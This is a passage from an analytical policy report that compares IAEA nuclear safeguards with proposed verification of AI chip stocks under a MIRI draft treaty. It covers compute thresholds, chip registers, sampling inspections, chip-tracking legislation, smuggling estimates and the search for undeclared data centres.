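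The threshold of 16 is too high for one of the draft's rules. The draft bans further training of older models above 10²³ FLOP, and 16 undeclared H100s could reach that in 73 days. An owner could therefore break this rule without having enough chips to have to declare them.

For new models, 130 chips is probably an underestimate. Scher and colleagues call their assumptions "realistic but optimistic", and DeepSeek's experience supports that description. The Chinese company reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections, for about 2.8 million chip-hours. Scher and colleagues put the run at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so each chip averaged about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a third of the rate they assume. At DeepSeek's rate, a 90-day run to 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 430 chips. Like the significant quantity, 130 chips is a cautious planning figure, and a project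 with fewer chips could still succeed by taking longer.

Chips differ from plutonium in that an owner with few of them can compensate by running them longer. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 11,700 H100-days, which 65 chips would supply in six months and a thousand chips in 12 days. A quantity of plutonium that is too small for a given bomb design stays too small however long its owner waits. Chips can also be reused, whereas a bomb destroys its plutonium, so the same 130 chips could complete four forbidden runs of this size a year.

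The figure of 130 chips also depends on the ceiling. A 90-day run would take about 1,300 chips at ControlAI's licensing line of 10²⁵ FLOP and 130,000 at Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁷. Better training methods would lower the number over time, since the computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year.

### The world stock

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which about 16 million were probably running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The stock had tripled in a year. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports a later Epoch count, from July 2026, of more than 60 very large data centres operating or under construction. Together they had about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing. That implies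 a total of about 44 million, though this is rough because some of the sites were unfinished.

Sales figures point to a similar total. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. Sales in 2025 came to about 13 million H100-equivalents. At that growth rate, sales in 2026 would be about 33 million, and the cumulative total would pass 50 million by the end of the year. Epoch's totals leave out smaller chipmakers and do not subtract worn-out chips, and most of its individual estimates are uncertain by about a factor of two.

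A stock of 44 million chips is enough for about 340,000 sets of 130. The IAEA has more than 200,000 significant quantities under safeguards, most of it plutonium in spent fuel, so the number of units to track would be similar. But the nuclear total built up over half a century, while at the 2026 rate of sales the world adds about 700 sets of chips a day. The chips are at least concentrated in a few countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Even 10 percent of the 44 million chips would make more than 30,000 sets.

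### The missing civilian grade

Most of these chips do ordinary work. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's running capacity at the end of 2025. Other chips were used to select the posts and advertisements that people see on social media, to run freely available models, or for work on biology and robotics. If chips came in grades as uranium does, this work would run on a lower grade that could not train a large model without months of further processing.

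AI chips have no equivalent of low-enriched uranium. In the IAEA's terms, they are all direct-use material. To train a model, a chip runs it forwards, as it would to answer a question, and then works backwards through similar arithmetic to adjust the weights. The operator of a data centre that serves customers could switch it to training by loading different software, which takes hours at most, whereas the IAEA estimates that turning low-enriched uranium into bomb parts takes 3 to 12 months. Another company can take over a whole data centre just as easily. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that Elon Musk's company xAI had built for its own models.

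Some companies sell chips specifically for inference, but these do not form a clear civilian grade because they can still contribute to training. Google introduced the TPUv7 in 2025 as a chip designed for inference, but offers it for training as well. Training also involves a great deal of inference. In reinforcement learning, now a major part of building advanced models, the model makes many attempts at a task and the training program adjusts the weights according to the results. Even a chip that could only run models could produce those attempts.

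The H20 is closer to a true inference grade, because its large memory suits it to running models while its slow arithmetic makes it poor at training. A state could still make up for the low speed by buying more chips. To reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, it would need about 870 H20s instead of 130 H100s, but it would not need a new kind of plant. By contrast, a state without enrichment equipment cannot make a bomb from ordinary reactor fuel, which is enriched to 3 to 5 percent, however much it buys.

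Recent evidence shows that inference and training performance can diverge. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as by speed. A separate analysis by Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A treaty that counted only H100-equivalents would therefore understate how many agents a country could run, which would matter a great deal if agents could do AI research. However, the trend does not create a safer grade of chip, because larger memories and faster connections also help with training.

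Another way to create a grade is to slow the connections between chips, since large training runs depend on fast ones. The United States tried this in 2022, when its export rules restricted chips that combined high speed with fast connections. NVIDIA responded with the H800, which kept the H100's speed but more than halved the rate at which chips exchange data. DeepSeek adapted its software to the slower connections and trained V3 on these chips, using three times the computation the MIRI ceiling would allow. In October 2023 the United States dropped connection speed from its test and restricted chips by computing power instead.

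Researchers at RAND, led by Gabriel Kulp, proposed a stricter version in 2024, in which each chip would communicate at full speed only with a fixed group of others. A group could run a large model together, but separate groups would struggle to train one. Whether this would work depends on the ceiling. One NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 rack, which contains 72 chips, has about 180 H100-equivalents and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP by itself in about 65 days. Much smaller groups would be safer, but the largest models need the combined memory of many chips, so they would become slow and costly to run. A 90-day run to Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 700 such racks exchanging data over slow links. Restricted connections could therefore help enforce a high ceiling, at least until engineers got better at training over slow links, but they would do little to enforce one as low as MIRI's.

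In 2021 NVIDIA tried to restrict one use of its chips by limiting how fast some gaming models could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. A few weeks later the company accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model, and by 2022 mining programs could get around it on most of the others. Engineers could build a much stronger lock for AI chips, but a state that broke it could use the same method on all its chips of that type. A state that wants more weapon-grade uranium, by contrast, has to enrich every kilogram.

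Chips have no civilian grade, so the MIRI draft regulates them by location. A chip in a declared and monitored building may run approved work, but the same chip in an undeclared cluster violates the agreement even if it is used only to answer customers' questions.

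## Counting the declared stock and checking the books

Under the MIRI draft, whether a chip complies depends on where it is, so inspectors would need an accurate list of declared chips and a way to check it against the hardware. The IAEA has done this for nuclear material since the 1970s. Inspectors can count uranium or plutonium that comes in solid, numbered pieces, but when it flows through a plant as liquid or powder they rely on measurements, which are never exact. Chips are numbered pieces, although the factories that make them have some of the problems of a chemical plant.

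### A year's books at a plutonium plant

The operator of a nuclear plant keeps books on the material in each part of the plant and records every delivery and shipment. About once a year the staff stop work, clean out the equipment and measure what is there. They then calculate the material balance:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

MUF stands for material unaccounted for. A plant that dissolves spent reactor fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium might begin the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receive another 8,000 kilograms in spent fuel and ship out 7,900 kilograms in product and waste. According to the books, 400 kilograms should remain. If the staff find only 370, the MUF is 30 kilograms, or nearly four significant quantities.

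This doesn't mean that anyone stole plutonium. Nobody can weigh the plutonium inside spent fuel, so the staff dissolve the fuel, work out the volume of liquid in a tank and analyse a small sample, and each step adds some error. Plutonium also sticks to pipes and filters, some of it leaves with the waste, and clerks make mistakes. Sometimes the MUF is negative, as if the plant had gained material. A MUF of exactly zero would be suspicious, because it could mean that the operator never measured the waste and assumed that it contained whatever was missing. The books would then balance even if somebody had taken the plutonium.

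Inspectors therefore need to know how large a MUF measurement error could explain. At plants of this kind the IAEA expects an error of about 1 percent of the plutonium that passes through. For 8 tonnes a year, that gives a standard deviation of 80 kilograms, so in about two thirds of years with no real loss the MUF would fall within 80 kilograms of zero. To keep false alarms down to 5 percent, inspectors would raise an alarm only above 1.65 standard deviations, or about 130 kilograms. But if somebody really had taken 130 kilograms, measurement errors would push the result below the alarm level half the time. For a 95 percent chance of an alarm, the loss has to be another 1.65 standard deviations larger:

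(1.65 + 1.65) × 80 kg ≈ 260 kg

That is more than 30 significant quantities. The example is realistic, since Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tonnes a year.

Balancing the books more often helps. About 670 kilograms would pass through the plant each month, with an error of about 7 kilograms, so a monthly balance could reveal a sudden loss of about 22 kilograms. That is still nearly three significant quantities, and someone who removed only a few kilograms a month could stay below the alarm level. Adding up the monthly results doesn't fully solve the problem, because some errors, such as those from a badly calibrated tank, recur every month instead of averaging out.

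### Plutonium in the pipes

By 1994 a plant at Tokai in Japan, which made plutonium fuel for reactors, had about 70 kilograms of plutonium that its operator could not measure accurately. The operator said it was dust inside the sealed boxes where machines handled the material. This was plausible, but the IAEA could not confirm it from outside the boxes. The operator spent about two years and $100 million dismantling and cleaning the equipment, and reduced the unmeasured amount to below 10 kilograms. The plutonium had been in the plant all along, but until the clean-out nobody could rule out that some had gone elsewhere.

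Material accounting did better at THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, though it was slow. A pipe broke and about 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel, containing some 160 kilograms of plutonium, leaked into a sealed chamber. The leak may have started in the summer of 2004, and staff overlooked warning signs from the chamber. The plant's accountants noticed that material was missing in March 2005. A camera inspection located the liquid in April, and the operator recovered it. The IAEA estimates that plutonium compounds can be turned into bomb parts in one to three weeks, so a government that had taken the plutonium could have done this long before the accountants noticed.

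Old stocks are even harder to check. The United States cannot account for about 2.4 tonnes of plutonium and 3.2 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme. Most of it probably ended up in waste, but no inspection today could prove this.

### Seals and cameras

To avoid measuring the same material twice, inspectors seal a container after measuring it. The seal shows whether anyone has opened the container, though it doesn't prevent them from doing so. The IAEA's traditional metal seals have unique marks inside that the agency photographs before use. An inspector later cuts the seal off and sends it to Vienna, where staff compare the marks with the photograph. If the seal is intact, the earlier measurement still counts. Cameras in storage areas and at doorways also record anything that moves in or out. Scher and colleagues quote IAEA figures of more than 23,000 seals, 1,400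 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors worldwide.

These tools depend on an unbroken record. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 IAEA cameras, including ones at workshops that made centrifuge parts. The agency could still count the centrifuges at declared enrichment plants, but it could no longer tell how many Iran had made in total, and it later concluded that it could not reconstruct the missing record. Chips are also manufactured items, so a chip register could develop the same kind of gap. At the 2026 rate of sales, a week without monitoring at the factories would leave more than 600,000 H100-equivalents with no reliable record of where they went.

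Seals would also be awkward on working AI servers, because technicians open them often. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, and faults in the chips or their memory caused about half of them. Not every fault requires a new part, but a large data centre still needs regular repairs. Seals make more sense for chips in storage or ones that inspectors have ordered the owner to switch off. In a working data centre, cameras on the doors and the spare-parts room would interfere less with repairs.

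### Checking a sample of numbered items

Most power reactors use fuel assemblies, which are long bundles of metal tubes filled with uranium. Each assembly has a number, so inspectors can compare the assemblies in the storage pond with a list. As long as the assemblies stay intact, the count involves no measurement error, and even one missing assembly needs an explanation. Chips are similar. If a data centre starts with 100,000 chips, receives 12,000, ships out 9,000 and destroys 1,000 under supervision, it should have exactly 102,000.

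Checking all of them would take a long time, so inspectors would check a random sample. Suppose a data centre declares N = 100,000 H100s and d = 130 are missing, enough for a forbidden training run in 90 days. The inspector picks n chips at random from the list and asks to see them. Each missing chip has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping the sample, so the chance that all of them escape is roughly (1 − n/N)ᵈ. If the inspector will tolerate a probability β of overlooking the loss, the necessary sample is

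n = N(1 − β^(1/d)).

This is the IAEA's sampling formula. For β = 0.05, it gives

100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/130)) ≈ 2,300.

Inspecting 2.3 percent of the chips therefore gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 130 missing. Spreading the loss across sites would not help a cheat. If ten such data centres each lost 13 chips, inspectors who checked 2,300 chips at one site would have only a 26 percent chance of finding a missing chip there, but if they checked 2,300 at each of the ten, they would again have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Reaching 95 percent at a single site with 13 chips missing would take more than 20,000 checks.

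The inspector would also find innocent mistakes. Suppose that one entry in a thousand is wrong because a technician replaced a chip and forgot to record it. A sample of 2,300 would then turn up two or three missing chips even if nobody had taken any, and about five if somebody had also taken 130. That difference is too small to show whether chips had been taken, so inspectors would have to trace every missing chip. This is easier than explaining a MUF at a plutonium plant, because each chip has its own delivery notes and repair records, whereas a kilogram of dissolved plutonium looks like any other.

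### The register in the MIRI draft

Under Article V of the MIRI draft, each government has 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register gives the location, type and number of the chips, the connections between them, and their serial numbers or other identifiers "where available". Governments update it at least every 90 days.

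The words "where available" leave a gap, because an inspector can sample from a list only if each chip on it has a number. Chips without one would need a tamper-evident tag.

Four months is also little time to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a country the size of the United States or China. Scher and colleagues suggest a staged alternative in which governments declare data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the following 30 days. This would suit a small inspectorate but would give governments more time to hide smaller sites.

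A quarterly register would go out of date quickly. At the 2026 sales rate, about 8 million H100-equivalents would enter use between one update and the next, almost a fifth of the stock in mid-2026. So the draft also controls movements. An owner must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within one country. The technical body must approve the move, and inspectors may watch it. When chips cross a border, both governments and the technical body agree on the route and who has custody along the way.

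Nuclear safeguards are looser than a rule requiring approval for every chip movement. States report changes in their nuclear material within 30 days after the end of each month. They give about two weeks' notice before packing exports of more than one effective kilogram, but they need no permission from the IAEA to move material domestically. Approving every chip movement would be a lot more work. For example, technicians regularly return faulty chips to the manufacturer, and waiting 14 days for each one would be impractical without standing approval for routine repairs.

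To get the certificate of destruction that takes a chip off the register, the owner must destroy the chip by an approved method under supervision, and may not salvage or resell parts without permission. The limit on salvage matters because an AI chip's memory could be useful in another chip even if the processor has failed.

The closest nuclear document to this register is the physical inventory listing, in which an operator lists all the material in one area by type, quantity, form and location. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares 24 IAEA tools with possible AI versions and proposes a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report" as the equivalent. It would cover AI chips, processors, memory, storage, cooling systems and networking hardware, which indicates whether an owner has built a cluster that can train large models. The idea is sound,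 but Krawec rates the report's feasibility as low for now because no organisation has the authority to demand it. The MIRI draft would create that authority, but only once governments had agreed to the whole arrangement.

### Why chip factories need a material balance

Chips can be counted individually only once they are finished and numbered. Before that, a chip factory has an uncertainty similar to a plutonium plant's. The H100's main processor is so large that only about 60 fit on a wafer, the thin silicon disc on which factories make chips. Some are always defective, and outsiders do not know how many. If 70 percent work but the manufacturer reports 65 percent, it could secretly keep three good processors from every wafer. At that rate, 44 wafers, fewer than two standard batches of 25, would supply a set of 130.

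Inspectors could prevent this by having the factory number every processor before testing and keep the rejects until officials have seen them destroyed. If the factory calculated the number of rejects by subtracting good chips from the total, its books would always balance, like those of the plutonium plant that never measured its waste.

The factory monitoring in the MIRI draft covers fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly, as well as the factories that make high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. An H100 needs five working stacks, and only two or three companies dominate the market for this memory. A manufacturer that diverted 130 H100s would also need 650 stacks, which would be missing from another company's books. Scher and colleagues note that perhaps two or three plants in the world can run the production lines that make most AI chips, so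 there are few factories to watch.

They cite the 1987 INF Treaty as a precedent. It allowed inspectors to stay at the gates of former missile factories for up to 13 years and weigh or X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Gate checks would be harder at a chip factory, because a missile stage is several metres long and 130 processors would fit in a car. The INF inspectors also stayed outside the buildings, while inspectors checking rejected chips would need to see inside the factories of one of the world's most secretive industries.

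### Baker's scheme and what it would cost

Baker worked out in 2023 how inspectors could check such accounts with methods that nuclear inspectors already use, though he stressed that this was an illustration, not a policy proposal. Under this scheme, owners could keep data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites or destruction facilities, or in transit between them for a limited time. Governments would also report the machines that make the chips.

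At data centres, inspectors would arrive at short notice, choose random serial numbers and ask to see the matching chips. Operators would have to keep new chips for a minimum period, so they could not explain every missing chip by saying it had just left. Inspectors would also look for undeclared chips by counting those in server rooms, comparing the building with its declared plans to find hidden rooms, and watching the exits so that nobody could remove equipment before it was inspected. In factories, instruments on the machines would measure output, and purchase records would show whether the factory had bought more raw material than it needed for the chips it reported. Baker counts at least five layers of protection against secret chips at undeclared sites. He tentatively considers the system very reliable, but it exists only on paper.

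Baker roughly estimated that the direct costs of inspections for AI would be lower than or similar to those of nuclear safeguards. The IAEA makes about 2,900 inspection visits a year, and he put the number of large data centres at between 100 and 1,000. He also estimated that the IAEA checks about 165,000 seals and other items a year. For AI, he assumed that a serious violation would need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, hidden in a world stock of 2.5 billion. Inspectors would then have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of catching it.

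The MIRI ceiling would require many more checks, because as few as 130 chips could break it. Sampling 2.3 percent of the 44 million H100-equivalents in use in mid-2026 would take about 1 million checks a year, about six times the IAEA's number. Newer chips each count as several H100s, but this hardly changes the number of checks. If chips were twice as fast, there would be half as many to sample from, but a cheat would also need only half as many.

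The checks would also have to be frequent. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month and of spent fuel within three months, roughly the time a state would need to turn each into a bomb. The chips in this example need 90 days, so an annual check could come nine months too late. Checking quarterly would take 4 million checks a year.

Baker assumed that examining one chip would take 100 chips out of service for a day, so data centres would lose about 0.6 percent of their computing time to an annual round of checks and about 2.5 percent to quarterly ones. Companies would object, though the loss is small compared with shutting the chips down. Continuous cameras, or a way of checking chips without stopping them, could reduce the need for sampling. Inspectors could also have many thousands of places to visit, because Baker was thinking of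 large data centres and the MIRI threshold of 16 covers far smaller ones. For this reason, Article V lets the technical body order governments to consolidate chips into fewer buildings.

### Making sure that a chip is the right chip

An inspector at a reactor can tell a fuel assembly from a steel dummy by measuring its radiation. A chip emits no comparable signal that identifies it. It may be under a metal heat sink inside a sealed server, and anyone can copy a printed serial number onto a cheaper chip. A false count is therefore easier to arrange with chips than with fuel, even though chips are simpler to count.

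Electronic checks could help inspectors identify chips. An NVIDIA H100 contains a secret key from the factory. An inspector can send the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and NVIDIA's published certificate shows whether the signature is genuine. This proves that the real chip answered, but not where it is. An owner who had moved the chip to a secret site could forward the number there and send back the signature. To prevent this, inspectors would have to disconnect the server from outside networks first or measure how quickly it replies. Chinese inspectors would also have to trust that NVIDIA had not made a second chip with the same key, and American inspectors would have to trust the same of Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips.

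Reply times can also show roughly where a chip is without a visit. TechSpot describes a system in which a chip exchanges messages with a distant server over a secure channel, and the server estimates the distance from how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A reply that arrives after ten milliseconds must come from within 1,000 kilometres, because the signal travels both ways. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer unless a device closer to the server has the chip's key.

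This method can usually identify the country a chip is in, according to the former engineer Tim Fist, cited by TechSpot. It could show that a chip exported to Germany was in China. It would struggle to tell Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait, because ordinary network delays are larger than the difference in signal travel time. More importantly for an agreement like MIRI's, it would not reveal that a government had moved chips from a declared data centre to a secret one 50 kilometres away.

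### Chip tracking in American law

The technology has moved beyond theory since Baker wrote. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports chip tracking, points to working prototypes on H100s. Alphabet already uses something similar to track its own AI chips across its data centres, according to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor chips in several locations. In late November 2026 the company said it would require the software at neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the software can track processors for US government audits.

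Congress is close to making some form of tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for advanced chips that go abroad. Lawmakers want to attach it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing objected when they began trying to do so in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal described him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. As of 5 December the bill was not law.

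In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, questioned whether tracking works, calling the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and a sponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA representatives had told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad supports Foster's account, at least for software that customers have no strong reason to defeat.

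The bill leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department, which could accept signals from the chip, statements from companies or inspections at the buyer's site. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the version a House committee passed in March requires inspections to be "periodic" but not random. An owner who knew the date could borrow chips to fill the gaps. Rehman also criticises the deadlines, because the department would have a year to introduce the first requirements, up from 180 days in the original bill. Companies would have to report when a mechanism could not confirm a chip's location or when they found signs of tampering.

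The same version would let the department record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, but would not require it to. Rehman wants the record to be mandatory, partly because a future treaty could use it. The record would be a useful start on a register, since American companies design most of the world's AI chips. But it would leave out chips installed in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing, and chips that Chinese companies make for use in China. The American and Chinese governments would still have to declare those.

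## Searching for stock that was never declared

All of these checks start from a list, so none of them can find what the list leaves out. An inspector who draws 2,300 serial numbers from a register of 100,000 will probably notice if 130 of the listed chips are gone, but cannot draw a chip that nobody registered. The same is true of a material balance. If a plant leaves 30 kilograms of plutonium out of its opening inventory and never mentions them again, they are absent from both sides of the sum and the MUF looks normal. The IAEA relied mainly on accounts of declared stock for about twenty years, until Iraq showed how much they could omit.

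### What inspectors missed in Iraq

From the 1970s, IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, to check the fuel for its research reactors. The fuel was the most sensitive material Iraq had declared, and it contained enough highly enriched uranium for about one bomb. Inspectors came roughly twice a year, counted the fuel and found all of it. On their last visit before the Gulf War, in November 1990, they again correctly found that none was missing.

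Iraq had spent most of the 1980s trying to enrich its own uranium in secret. Thousands of people worked on the programme, some at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors did not routinely visit. The programme relied mainly on calutrons, large machines that use magnets to separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb but later abandoned them as wasteful, so few experts expected anyone to revive the method.

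Western intelligence agencies missed most of the programme too. American planners had two nuclear targets on their list when the air war began in January 1991, but more than twenty nuclear sites were later found. The ceasefire terms let inspectors go anywhere in Iraq, and in June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a military base while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. Iraq admitted the enrichment work soon afterwards.

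In 1995 Iraq also admitted that it had planned to use the safeguarded fuel. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash programme to extract the uranium and build one bomb within months. The inspectors found the fuel intact that November because Iraqi engineers were not yet ready to cut it up, and the bombing then stopped their work.

### How the Additional Protocol looks for omissions

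Safeguards agreements already covered all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not, but gave inspectors few ways to look for undeclared material. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that about 140 states have since brought into force.

Besides nuclear material, states under the protocol declare uranium mines, research on enrichment that uses no uranium, workshops that make centrifuge parts, every building on a nuclear site, and exports of specialised equipment. A state that wants to hide an enrichment plant therefore has to keep many statements consistent, some of which can be checked against other countries' reports. If one country reports selling special steel for centrifuges and the buyer declares no centrifuge workshop, the IAEA has a reason to ask questions.

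Inspectors can also visit places that hold no declared material, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces there with cotton cloths. Laboratories then search the cloths for particles about a thousandth of a millimetre wide. A particle of highly enriched uranium cannot have come from a plant that has only ever made reactor fuel. In 2003 inspectors found such particles in a Tehran workshop even though Iran had renovated the building before letting them take samples.

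Particles can also show when plutonium was last purified, because one form of plutonium decays steadily into americium and the proportion of the two changes over time. North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990, but the IAEA's samples indicated that it had done so several times.

With this information, the IAEA now concludes that all nuclear material in just over 70 countries is in peaceful use. For most other countries, it draws that conclusion only about the material they have declared. Even the broader conclusion is a judgement that inspectors have found no sign of hidden material.

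### Iran's uranium since June 2025

Iran shows how quickly inspectors can lose track of a stock they once knew well. Until June 2025 the IAEA regularly measured Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent. Israel began bombing the country's nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites.

In its latest report, sent to member states on 13 November 2026, the IAEA still estimates the stock at 440.9 kilograms, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The estimate is for the day the bombing began, and by the time of the report the material had gone 17 months without the monthly checks that the agency's guidelines call for. Iran stored the uranium in cylinders about the size of a diver's air tank, so a single truck could have moved all of it.

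Since the strikes of June 2025, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, most recently in September 2026. Its Russian fuel, enriched to 4.5 percent, is among the nuclear material in Iran that worries inspectors least.

Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing started. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the IAEA as saying that it does not know the plant's "exact location", its status or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets, but a senior diplomat told Reuters that its location remained unknown.

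Iran says that talks on inspections cannot proceed while the United States threatens further attacks. It has also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes as a precedent for the military action that their draft permits as a last resort against a state building superintelligence. Iran's case suggests a drawback that their commentary on the article does not discuss. Bombing a declared data centre would destroy many of its chips, but it would probably also end the inspections, and nobody outside the country would then know how many chips had survived or where they had gone.

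### Finding a hidden data centre

Chip inspectors would have no equivalent of the cotton cloth. A room that held 130 H100s last month looks like any other empty room, and nothing on the walls shows what the chips were doing. The most useful physical traces are electricity use and heat, and both stop when the owner switches the chips off. Chip inspectors would therefore depend more on paperwork and people than nuclear inspectors do.

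Scher and colleagues would begin with mandatory reporting, backed by several years of sales records from chipmakers and server makers. The records would show who bought chips and failed to report them. They expect that even secret government projects bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. But a seller's records may end with the first buyer, who can resell the chips.

Satellites and electricity data would help find the larger sites. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. Ten thousand of them need about 14 megawatts, which requires a substation and a lot of cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Thermal cameras can also detect the heat. In 2025 an environmental group used aerial thermal images to show that more than 30 gas turbines were running at xAI's data centre in Memphis, about twice as many as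 the company had applied to keep there. Scher and colleagues worry that a government could hide a data centre at a site that already uses a lot of power, and suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter.

Interviews and whistleblowers matter for data centres of every size, because even a small one needs suppliers, electricians and cooling engineers. Scher and colleagues consider whistleblowers more useful to foreign inspectors than to a country's own police, who have other ways of finding out. They reason that governments would sign such an agreement only when many people were worried about AI, so some of those people would come forward. Iraq is a reason for caution, since thousands of people worked on its secret nuclear programme and inspectors learned almost nothing about it before the war.

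The appendix to the MIRI draft combines these methods in a timetable. The table shows the timetable alongside the group's estimates of how hard clusters are to find. Its power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registration | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
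| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 1 day | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | 117 days | Day 100 | Possibly quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 2 years | Year 2 | Likely to be challenging |

For most cluster sizes, the registration deadline falls shortly before a cluster that started work on the first day could finish a forbidden run. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it conflicts with the 120-day deadline in Article V. It also leaves little margin, and a cluster of 130 chips could finish a forbidden run ten days before it had to be registered.

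Public surveys support the top row of the table. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, an open database last updated on 23 November 2026, uses satellite images and permits to estimate the computing capacity and power use of large sites. The more than 60 sites in Epoch's July count averaged about 200,000 H100-equivalents each. Analysts can also assess sites in China. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November report on a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

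The surveys provide much less information about the rows below. Roughly 32 million of the world's H100-equivalents were outside those 60 sites, some in big data centres that the analysts had not covered and the rest in smaller ones. Scher and colleagues expect most chips to be registered quickly because relatively few facilities hold the vast majority of them. Their chart of this concentration uses a 2025 data set by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, which covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the computing power in AI supercomputers. The chart may understate how many chips are in small clusters, which attract less publicity than large ones.

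The main difficulty in finding a cluster of 10,000 chips is telling what is inside a building. Thousands of ordinary data centres worldwide use several megawatts or more, and from above they look much like AI data centres. Satellite images could narrow the search, but inspectors would need sales records or a visit to confirm what a building contains. Intelligence agencies have better images and intercepted communications, so MIRI's estimate of "relatively easy" may be right for them.

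Power use is little help in finding a set of around 130 chips. The set would draw about 180 kilowatts, less than many large supermarkets, and newer chips would need less. A centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year uses a similar amount of power, which is one reason the IAEA has never been able to find such plants by their electricity use.

### Smuggled chips and the opening inventory

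Smugglers have supplied Chinese companies with many AI chips that American export rules stop them from buying legally. Scher and colleagues estimate the number at 100,000 to 1 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

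Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. Its researchers first added up the chips reported missing in indictments and news stories, for a total of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Half of these came from one case, in which prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. Another 111,000 came from Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, which imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips according to press reports. NVIDIA found about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has proved most of these allegations in court. The researchers assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling comes to light, with 25 percent as their middle guess, and allowed for false reports. This gave about 530,000.

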